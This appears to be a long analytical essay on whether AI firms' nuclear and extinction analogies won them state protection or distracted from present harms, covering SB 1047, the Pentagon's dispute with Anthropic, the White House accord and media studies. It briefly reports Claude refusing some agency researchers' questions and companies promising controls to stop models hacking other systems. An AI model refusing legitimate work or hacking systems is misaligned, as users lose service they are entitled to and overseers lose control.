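Alex Karp has called for a national effort more openly than any other executive. He runs Palantir, which sells data software to armies and intelligence agencies, rather than a frontier lab. In July 2023, days after the film *Oppenheimer* opened, he published a guest essay on AI weapons in The New York Times, titled *Our Oppenheimer Moment*. He expected these weapons to shape the politics of this century as nuclear arms had shaped the last. Karp conceded that nobody understood the newest language models well, but he opposed a pause because America's rivals would not stop. He wanted the state and the technology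 industry to work together much more closely. Meyer (2023), in *Palantir’s Alex Karp promotes the A.I. military-industrial complex*, noted that Karp was the latest of many people, including the film's director, to compare AI to the atomic bomb.

Karp repeated the theme to the Senate that December in his *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (2023). In 2025 Karp and Zamiska, his co-author and colleague, called outright for a new Manhattan Project uniting the government and technology companies. The Nation (2025) described this as support for a global arms race. Karp treats the danger of AI as a reason to build it. On his argument, if rivals will make AI weapons anyway, the more terrible the weapons are, the more urgent it is to have them first. Palantir would profit if governments agreed, but Karp could still be right about the rivals.

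In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar idea its top recommendation, calling for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. The government would gain the power to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Defense Department would give the industry's orders priority with suppliers. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who promoted the plan, also advised Karp.

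Contractors on the original Manhattan Project got much less. The government owned the factories. DuPont, which built the plutonium works at Hanford, agreed to work for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. After the war, Congress made fissile material a government monopoly, and it did not let private companies own reactors until 1954. Executives who invoke the Manhattan Project may be thinking of its scale, but if legislators applied the project's terms to AI, the companies' shareholders would be left with very little.

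On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, which it compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order told the Department of Energy, which runs the laboratories that designed the bomb, to combine its supercomputers and scientific data in one platform for training AI to do research. In December the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Nvidia and Palantir. The order provided no new money, and its priorities were research fields such as biotechnology, critical materials and nuclear energy. The comparison to the Manhattan Project had become official language, but this isn't evidence that executives had persuaded anyone by using it, since American politicians have called for new Manhattan Projects on many subjects, from energy to cancer.

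*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), by Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, gives the most developed critical account of how fear and state support might work together. It starts from the idea of a risk threshold, the level of risk a society is willing to bear. Reactors and other safety-critical systems have established thresholds, but AI has none. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that the labs and AI safety organisations have filled the gap with their own judgement, which has been distorted by a supposed arms race and speculative talk of extinction. They call the result "safety revisionism", in which labs replace the established methods of safety engineering with vaguer ones, and armed forces then adopt AI faster and with weaker guarantees.

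This argument holds even if the executives are sincere. Someone who believes that China may soon build a superintelligence will find it hard to worry about the error rate of a targeting system. However, armed forces have their own reasons to hurry, and it is difficult to tell how much of their haste comes from the labs.

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026). The following month Anthropic partnered with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after America's warheads, on a tool for spotting dangerous nuclear knowledge in conversations with AI. The tool is probably the clearest case of talk about weapons leading to work with the state. The contracts support the critics' case less, because all four companies had the same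 ceiling even though Google's Sundar Pichai has presented AI much more calmly than Anthropic's Dario Amodei or xAI's Elon Musk.

### Licences and moats

A licence or safety audit costs a company roughly the same whatever its size. A $1 million bill would barely affect a firm with billions in revenue, but it could bankrupt a start-up. A large company may therefore welcome a rule that costs it money if the rule puts its rivals out of business. Business people call this kind of barrier a moat.

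The journalist Bode, in *Selling You The End Of The World*, thinks executives use doomsday scenarios to frighten lawmakers into passing rules that the companies get to write. He expects such rules to hinder smaller and foreign competitors without addressing surveillance or pollution. Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Tech Futures*, traces the tactic to the 1970s, when Gene Amdahl, a former IBM engineer, complained that IBM's sales staff spread "fear, uncertainty, and doubt" about his new company's computers. On this account, AI companies spread fear about their own products to show that only they can be trusted to build and even regulate the technology.

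The comparison with IBM overlooks that Anthropic is warning about its own model, whereas IBM's customers became nervous about Amdahl's machines and bought IBM's. Anthropic's warning helps it only if listeners conclude that its rivals would be worse and that the government should restrict them without restricting Anthropic, and lawmakers might not conclude that.

In 2024 California legislators considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required AI developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. It would also have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would not have applied directly to most start-ups. If the companies had issued their 2023 warnings to bring about heavy regulation, they should have welcomed the bill.

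| Company | What its leaders had said | Position on SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman signed the extinction statement and suggested a licensing agency to the Senate in May 2023 | Opposed it and asked for federal rules instead |
| Google | Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed the extinction statement | Opposed it |
| Meta | LeCun, its chief AI scientist, dismissed fears of catastrophe | Opposed it |
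| Anthropic | Amodei signed the extinction statement | Asked for changes, then wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs |
| xAI | Musk had called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons | Musk backed it, calling it a tough call |

OpenAI and Google, whose leaders had warned of extinction, opposed the bill, as Meta did. OpenAI said it could slow innovation and drive talent out of California. That position is hard to reconcile with the view that OpenAI had asked for licences because it wanted them. But more than a hundred current and former employees of the leading labs signed a letter supporting the bill.

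A critic can answer that companies seek only the rules they write themselves, and Anthropic's conduct partly supports this. It asked legislators to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models and to limit penalties in cases where no harm had yet occurred, and it got much of what it wanted. But those changes loosened the bill for everyone, which seems an unlikely way to keep competitors out. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

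David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI, made the best-known accusation of regulatory capture in October 2025. Jack Clark of Anthropic had just published an essay in which he admitted he was afraid and called AI "a real and mysterious creature". Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups. Clark told Bloomberg that he found the attack perplexing. He told Sacks that Anthropic had learnt from working with start-ups and now saw the importance of a single federal standard. A week later Amodei pointed out that SB 53, a California transparency law that Anthropic had endorsed, exempted firms with annual revenue below $500 million.

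The exemption is a good answer to the complaint about start-ups. It is a weaker answer for medium-sized rivals, or for companies that give their models away and can't control what users do with them afterwards. It also can't establish Anthropic's motive, which was the subject of Sacks's accusation, because a company might support a mild law now in the hope of a stricter one later. But the laws Anthropic actually supported would have been a poor way to achieve the purpose he described.

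Amodei's comparison of chip exports to arming North Korea fits the capture argument better than anything Clark wrote. Chinese firms compete with Anthropic, often at much lower prices, and would find that harder without advanced chips. A ban on exporting the chips to China would therefore protect Anthropic from competition and cost it nothing, even if Amodei cares only about security. But he did not get a ban, and when he made the remark, the government was moving to let Nvidia sell its H200 processors to China.

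### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic was the frontier lab that came closest to being a partner the state could not do without. In June 2024 the company said it was the first to put frontier models on the government's classified networks, according to Harris and Cho's briefing for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Officials reportedly used its model Claude to analyse intelligence, plan operations and do cyber work. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, describes how defence leaders realised that Anthropic was indispensable, and what they would risk if they lost access. The discovery alarmed them and helped to start a quarrel.

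The Pentagon wanted contracts to let the military use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. It objected to the surveillance on principle, but to the weapons because it thought current models were too unreliable and would endanger soldiers and civilians.

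During the talks, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile, according to a defence official cited by Futurism. The official said Amodei replied, "You could call us and we'd work it out." Anthropic disputed this. In late February 2026, Michael accused Amodei on X of having a "God-complex" and wanting personal control of the US military, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The Pentagon gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February to drop its conditions, according to Fortune (2026).

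Anthropic refused. Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Rosen (2026), who directs an Oxford programme on technology policy, called the designation unprecedented for an American company. Hegseth also declared that no firm doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. If the Pentagon had enforced this literally, Anthropic would have lost the cloud services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

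The government could replace Anthropic's Claude, but not immediately. The Republic reported that Trump gave the Pentagon six months to remove it because it was so deeply embedded in classified systems, including those used in the war with Iran. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply classified networks, and by 1 May the Pentagon had reached agreements with Google, xAI and six other technology companies.

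In June the Department of Commerce reportedly went further, imposing export controls on two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, three days after their release. The controls barred all foreign nationals from using the models, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer in response, and the restrictions lasted until 30 June. This was the closest the government came to treating an AI model like a weapon. The restriction was the same kind that Amodei had urged the government to place on chips to keep them from foreign rivals.

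The Pentagon used two different laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and courts have since ruled on both designations. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

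The appeals court did not find that Anthropic had meant harm. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour. They relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from some researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The dissenting judge thought the law required malice.

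Anthropic asked the court in October to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, 2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warned in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that until Anthropic wins, federal contractors that rely on its models face legal risk and disruption. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael said on television that the company was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the shares were falling back towards their offer price as he spoke.

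The dispute probably cost Anthropic little money directly. Its contract was worth at most $200 million, about 1.4 per cent of its annual revenue at February's rate, and by May that rate had more than tripled. Claude became the most downloaded free app on Apple's American store the day after Trump's order. None of these gains came from the state, and the episode counts against the claim that bomb comparisons win official protection.

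The dispute also only partly supports Khlaaf and Myers West's argument. Anthropic had brought a technology without established safety guarantees into classified military work, much as they describe. But the company then insisted on a stricter reliability standard for autonomous weapons than its customer, the Pentagon, wanted, and the Pentagon pressed it to lower that standard.

### How much damage did the analogy do?

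Several commentators think Anthropic's own nuclear language helped bring on the punishment. The technology analyst Ben Thompson made this case in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* by taking Amodei's remark about North Korea literally. He argued that a government can't be indifferent to who holds nuclear weapons, because they change what other countries dare to do. If a private company had developed them and then tried to dictate terms to the military, the United States would have had every incentive to destroy that company. To the extent that AI is comparable, Anthropic is building a power that could rival the state. Thompson concluded that Anthropic must either accept a subordinate position or expect the government to destroy it or remove Amodei.

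Noah Smith, who counts Amodei as a friend, agreed with Thompson in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* He argued that a state has to hold a monopoly on force, which is why Americans may own guns but not working tanks or atomic bombs. Many people in the industry, including Amodei, expect AI to become at least as powerful as a nuclear weapon, so a company that insists on full control of it is in effect asking to own one. Smith also quoted Karp's warning that companies that both take everyone's white-collar jobs and defy the military will be nationalised. Three years earlier, Karp had used Oppenheimer to argue for a partnership.

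The film that inspired him includes a scene closer to Thompson's point, and *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (Torenberg, 2026) opens with it. Oppenheimer, who had no veto over the bomb's use, says that he feels he has blood on his hands. President Truman mocks him and tells him that the people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki care about who dropped the bomb, not who built it.

Thompson's argument depends on AI models rivaling the US military, and he thinks current models obviously do not. The argument explains why a government might one day want control of Anthropic, but it is a much weaker justification for what happened in February 2026. Smith quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who accepts that private firms probably shouldn't set such limits on the armed forces. Ball argues that the Pentagon could simply have cancelled the contract. He thinks that by threatening the company's whole business instead,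 it told every investor that private property lasts only until the government wants it.

*The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026), by the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, links the dispute to regulatory capture. The think tank argues that comparing AI to nuclear weapons was always partly a way to cast a few labs as responsible stewards and keep others out. The labs had not expected a government to agree that AI was too dangerous to leave unchecked and then reject them as the stewards. The think tank also doubts that the dispute was about anything very practical, because the military mostly needs help with text, code and analysis.

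There is little evidence that the analogy itself gave the Pentagon its arguments, though the irony is real. Michael complained on television about terms of service. He asked what use a supplier was to weapons makers if it banned weapons work (a broader ban than the two exceptions Anthropic describes). The appeals court worried that software might refuse an order in the middle of an operation. A navigation system that its maker could restrict would raise the same worry without any comparison to a bomb. Thompson, Smith and the Takshashila Institution supplied the nuclear reasoning from outside, and the Pentagon might well have acted the same way if Amodei had never mentioned North Korea.

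### Shares for the state

A government that regards AI companies as vital can also ask to own part of them. In June 2026 Trump told reporters that making the public partners in AI "would be a beautiful thing", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*. In July it emerged that Altman had discussed giving the government 5 per cent of OpenAI. He suggested that other leading labs contribute the same share to a public fund, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*. Trump said in October that he might consider deals with OpenAI and Anthropic but ruled out nationalising the leading companies, as Sen reports in *Trump Floats Potential US Government Stake in Nvidia?*

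For a shareholder, a 5 per cent stake may be a reasonable price for the government's goodwill. The stake would give the state a reason to want the company to succeed, which is the partnership that critics fear. But a politician can take the nuclear comparison further than Altman would like. In October, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) called AI a weapon of mass destruction that the country can't leave to oligarchs.

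Nvidia has become as indispensable as any AI lab without warning about AI's dangers. Jensen Huang has compared AI to microwaves, not bombs, and complained that there are too many warnings. When he lost his post as chief executive in the autumn, Trump called Nvidia critical to America's lead over China, and the board reinstated Huang within two weeks. Mint reports allegations that the White House lobbied intensely, but Huang denies that Trump pressured the board. Trump then said it was probably not too late for the government to take a stake. The conservative columnist Daniel Horowitz expects a bailout. In *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, he argues that national security must not become "a blank check" for companies that have borrowed too much.

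Horowitz worries about the same protection as critics of the bomb comparison do, but he is answering the argument that America must beat China. A company can make that argument without saying that its product might kill everyone. Nvidia seems to have gained protection just by selling something that the government thinks the country needs.

### The rebuffs and the accord

In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation and a summer of incidents involving AI agents, Amodei published an essay asking for outside evaluators inside the labs and a slower pace of development. Altman and Musk supported him. At about this time he also went further than his remark about chips, saying in Barron's' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Compares AI Risks to Nuclear Weapons, Proposes Safeguards* that powerful models may soon look "less like airplanes or automobiles and more like weaponizable nuclear materials".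 Companies can sell a certified aeroplane to anyone, but no government lets them sell plutonium that way.

Trump rejected the idea at once. He wrote that all AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) President" and claimed that regulation would help China. An article in GZERO Media that quotes his message also sees self-interest on the companies' part. It says they were short of money and data centres, so a general slowdown would have eased the pressure on them without letting a rival get ahead. According to the Polish station RMF24, Vice-President Vance asked why people at the forefront of AI were crying out that they had created Frankenstein's monster, and told them to deal with it themselves and not come to the government for regulation.

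Neither man denied that AI was important. Trump wrote that whoever wins AI wins, so he had accepted that the technology is decisive, but he rejected the conclusion that it needs special rules. This is a serious setback for the capture argument, because the officials who would have to write the protective rules had heard the warnings and refused to write them.

On 29 September the same government held a ceremony where Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI, joined Trump in signing the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company promised to have internal controls to stop its models from hacking other systems, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to review the audits. The accord is voluntary. Trump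 called it "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal means of enforcement. At the ceremony, Vance praised working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving the accord legal force.

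The accord looks more like partnership than anything that came before it. The companies appeared beside the president as responsible stewards, and they accepted no penalties. However, the accord includes no licences, and it puts no burden on smaller rivals because it binds only those who signed. The signatories also had very different records. Meta and Nvidia had the same standing as Anthropic, which the Pentagon was still calling a security risk.

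The government has not treated the companies only as friends, either. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer and competition law, is investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that give them a "moat". He is also a vice-chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the group of officials that Trump set up in October to coordinate policy. People in charge of policy are thus using the accusation of regulatory capture to argue against any new rules, whereas Bode wants rules that protect workers and consumers.

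Conrad Stosz, a former leader at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, objects more narrowly that the companies are not asking for stronger oversight by government agencies. He says they want to write the audit criteria and choose the evaluators themselves, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Quảng Ninh. The same article reports that OpenAI supported independent audits in case the government issued no rules. This suggests that at least one company saw audits as a fallback, but the accord adopted the part that suits the companies.

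Companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, and this works tolerably well because the law defines what the auditors must check and a public board can punish them for doing it badly. AI audits have no such law or board. Oversight of nuclear power is stricter still, because the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at every commercial plant. Amodei's proposal for evaluators inside the labs resembles this, but he asked for third parties rather than officials.

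Officials met the six companies on 3 December to set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by the end of January 2027. Its board committee should also aim to have met by the end of January. The White House's announcement, as CNA reports it, mentions no common standard for the audits and no government role in choosing the auditors.

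## Does talk of catastrophe draw attention away from present harms?

Six AI companies' main promise in the White House accord was to stop their models from hacking other systems. Some critics would rather governments asked about the damage AI companies do in their ordinary business. They argue that warnings of a future catastrophe distract the public and lawmakers from that damage.

The linguist Emily Bender argued to the BBC in 2026 that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms, as part of her wider case against inflated claims about AI. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her as saying that the companies tell people to "look over here" and ignore the environmental destruction and labour exploitation. According to Tech Policy Lab, she also raised concerns in National Geographic about privacy and the effects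 of chatbots on mental health.

*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI executives' talk of catastrophe with the way cigarette companies responded to evidence against smoking. Kayser-Bril is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a European group that monitors automated decision-making. In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss that evidence. They decided to ask for more research rather than attack the evidence directly, and other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril thinks AI executives have found a new method, which is to talk about a much larger harm that hasn't happened yet. He notes that even the nuclear energy industry always played down the risk of accidents.

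Kayser-Bril's main example is the European Union. In early 2023 its politicians were negotiating the AI Act and discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information. The open letters on pausing AI and on extinction followed. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the words of the extinction statement, and seconds later she praised the voluntary rules AI companies had designed in the United States. Kayser-Bril says she then pushed for a weaker AI Act.

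These events show that officials were talking about extinction within months of the letters, but not that this displaced other concerns. The AI Act became law in 2024 with rules on high-risk uses such as hiring and on labelling deepfakes. Kayser-Bril's evidence of motive is also weak. He points out that the executives who signed the pause letter didn't pause, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic hadn't signed it. He cites as a precedent Musk's 2013 plan for the hyperloop, a system of passenger capsules. He says Musk used it to block a high-speed railway in California, but the state began building the railway two years later.

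AlgorithmWatch had taken a milder position the year before. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) wrote that the organisation takes both current and long-term risks seriously, and they complained about extreme optimism as much as extreme pessimism.

Warnings could divert public concern, press coverage, or the time and money of legislators and funders. Voters might go on worrying about deepfakes while a parliamentary committee spends its year on superintelligence, so evidence about voters tells us little about the committee. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the distraction argument in numbered premises. They ask whether the warnings really caused each supposed shift in attention, and whether the shift took anything away from present harms. They find the argument largely unsupported.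 (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.)

### Public concern

The best evidence is about the public. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice, and reported the results in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in PNAS in April 2025. They recruited everyone through Prolific, balanced the samples for gender and political ideology, and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

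The three main groups of participants each read five headlines with their opening lines, about either existential threats from AI, its immediate dangers or its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms and, in the later experiments, how likely the harms were within ten years and how much impact they would have. If catastrophe distracts people, those who read about it should give lower ratings to immediate harms.

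| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Effect of the existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
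| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

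A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted theirs because they tested 69 hypotheses, and with that many, a few will look significant by luck.

The existential headlines made catastrophe seem somewhat more possible, raising ratings by 0.28, or 7 per cent of the range of a five-point scale. Ratings of immediate harms mostly rose slightly or did not change. The exception was in the second experiment, where ratings of the impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42, narrowly missing the usual threshold for statistical significance. There was no fall in the third experiment, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one chosen at random. Chance is therefore the more likely explanation. However, half the participants in the second experiment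 were British and none in the third were, so an effect in Britain remains possible.

Participants also thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. Their main worries included bias, misinformation and job losses.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the argument, that people who read about extinction stop caring about bias. But the study tested the effect of only one short reading, more than a year after ChatGPT came out, when even the control group had presumably heard a lot about both. Participants could also give every harm a high score, whereas a legislator with time for one bill has to choose. Some participants did rank outcomes and decide whether to sign a petition, which is closer to a real choice, but the article focuses on the ratings.

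Talk of extinction may also not hold the public's attention long enough to draw it away from other issues. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigns centred on existential risk have not produced lasting mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth.

### What newspapers covered

A survey experiment can't show what editors print or what legislators put on their agenda. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly says that Hoes and Gilardi's result doesn't settle questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention. To measure press coverage, researchers have to count articles.

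*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined English-language news from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. It used the language model GPT-4o to find and sort the negative effects of AI that the articles described. Of the 16,312 articles that described any, 50.6 per cent covered risks to society, mainly economic damage and deception, 32.9 per cent covered legal matters and rights, such as privacy and discrimination, and 7.24 per cent covered existential risks. An article could count in several categories.

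Extinction was therefore a minor theme, and most of the harms that critics call neglected received far more coverage. The exception was environmental damage, which appeared in 1.86 per cent of the articles, about a quarter as many as existential risk. The gap was wider in right-leaning outlets, where 9.1 per cent of articles covered existential risk and 0.7 per cent covered the environment, than in left-leaning outlets, where the figures were 6.8 and 2.4 per cent. Editors' politics may explain some of the neglect, and the counts cannot show whether newspapers would have written more about data centres if executives had said less about extinction.

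The percentages are also rough. GPT-4o often disagreed with the human coders, so the researchers kept only the six categories in which it found at least 70 per cent of the examples. About three-quarters of the articles they tried to collect were missing or behind paywalls or sign-up pages.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same researchers, applied a different classification to coverage in six countries. Depending on the country, deliberate misuse appeared in 31 to 39 per cent of articles, and socioeconomic and environmental harms together in 25 to 45 per cent. Both studies drew on the same news database, so the second is only a partial check on the first. The second also found that outlets could mean very different things by AI safety. Right-leaning outlets wrote about the annihilation of humankind, while left-leaning ones wrote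 about guardrails that users can easily break.

Both studies pool almost three years of news, so they don't show how coverage changed over time, which is what the distraction argument is about. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares articles from before and after the chatbot's launch. The share of articles with language about danger rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent, and words of warning became up to three times as common. Coverage became more alarmed, but the researchers counted warnings about any danger, including fraud and lost jobs, not only catastrophe.

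*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) comes closer to testing this. It examined argumentative texts from the Swedish public debate and found that the emphasis on short-term risks had grown since ChatGPT's release, while long-term risks were not very present. The sample was small, and the paper contrasts Sweden with the United States, where AI developers seem to talk more about the long term. In Sweden, at least, the growing debate about AI brought more attention to present harms.

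### What legislators discussed

Talk of catastrophe has reached parliaments. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes four American senators, including Chuck Schumer, who wanted a policy framework based on how likely and how large the risks of AGI are. In Britain, however, the House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

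Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The senators heard 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses, overwhelmingly from the technology industry. Leach argues that these witnesses shaped what legislators thought AI was and which rules seemed possible, and made other approaches look unworkable or even anti-American. This supports the critics' belief that industry has too much influence over the agenda. But two of the six hearings were about present harms, specifically election deepfakes and the harm AI does to journalism.

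Leach's historical example suggests that optimism can hide harm just as well as fear of catastrophe can. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester in the 1950s, and its spread eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. An organisation representing farm workers sued university officials for spending taxes on a machine that benefited a few private interests, and many people dismissed the machine's opponents as "antitechnology".

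AI committees in American states have also emphasised benefits over risks. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, analysed all 18 reports that these committees had published. They found this emphasis consistently, and the discussion of risks tended to be brief and unspecific. If present harms get too little space in such reports, the space given to promised benefits is a more obvious cause than any given to extinction.

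Work has become a larger part of parliamentary debate about AI. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), which covers speeches in 33 parliaments, found that AI's share of all substantive speech rose from 1.06 to 1.70 per cent between 2023 and 2026, while the share of AI debate connected to work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 per cent. Speech about AI and work therefore roughly tripled as a share of the total, from about 0.2 to 0.6 per cent. Not all of it was about harm, since some concerned skills and productivity. Still, warnings of extinction continued throughout the period, and a decline in attention to workers would have been easy to see in these figures.

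Government action also suggests that talk of catastrophe has not drawn attention away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues note that in 2024 California's Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the bill aimed at catastrophic risk, but signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and job displacement.

The evidence on money is much weaker. Swoboda and colleagues mention that AI ethics organisations have continued to receive funding, but they can't say how much those organisations would have received without the talk of catastrophe. A foundation that starts paying for research on extinction might cut its grants for AI ethics, or for something unrelated to AI. Swoboda and colleagues also concede that some priorities conflict. Removing bias from training data, for example, may do nothing to prevent extinction.

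The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, rejects the idea that people must choose between concern about present harms and concern about catastrophe. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), his reply to a *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about AI doomsday, he asks why they shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. An essay in Noema warns that talk of extinction could distract regulators and researchers from surveillance and disinformation. It also argues that a flawed AI system in charge of nuclear weapons is more likely to cause mass death than a superintelligent one, and that dealing with present problems would reduce the long-term danger too. To the extent that this is right, the same rules could address both kinds of risk.

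### Harm that needs no hype

Some critics of the industry think that debunking its claims has itself become a distraction. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer define AI hype as a promise that a tool can do something, or soon will, when it can't or won't. Calling a claim hype is therefore a statement about the technology, but they think the important questions are about who uses the technology and for what. They write that hardly any problem would be solved if all the hype vanished.

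Blix and Glimmer's main economic example is wages. They agree with Bender and her co-author Alex Hanna that predictions of automation work as advertising, but point out that the advertising is for investors and corporate customers, while workers hear a threat. An employer who can plausibly say that software might replace someone can more easily refuse that person a raise, even if the software does the job rather badly. Blix and Glimmer compare this with fast fashion and IKEA furniture, which took over much of the market by being cheaper, not better. A licensed therapist might end up supervising ten chat windows at once, and companies might replace trained junior programmers with people given a few weeks of instruction in writing prompts.

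Blix and Glimmer make a similar argument about surveillance. The US State Department has used AI to scan social media posts and cancel visas. The software will flag the wrong people, which a critic of hype would call a failure. But Blix and Glimmer think these errors help to silence people, because anyone who might be flagged by mistake has a reason to keep quiet.

Safety advocates also object when critics dismiss AI as hype, but they do so because they say the systems are powerful, or soon will be, and the warnings may therefore be true. Blix and Glimmer's objection doesn't depend on the systems being powerful. They deny that current language models think or plot, and the harms they describe would continue even if the models never improved. Testing a model for dangerous abilities or slowing its development might reduce the risk of catastrophe, but neither would stop an employer from using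 the model to hold down pay.

Blix and Glimmer are a little unfair to the people they criticise, as they partly admit when they say that most critics of hype know the industry does political and economic damage. *What's Really Artificial About AI is AI Itself*, an In These Times interview with Bender and Hanna, describes AI as a new form of Taylorism, the practice of breaking skilled work into simple tasks that managers can control. The interview's introduction says that hype scares workers into compliance.

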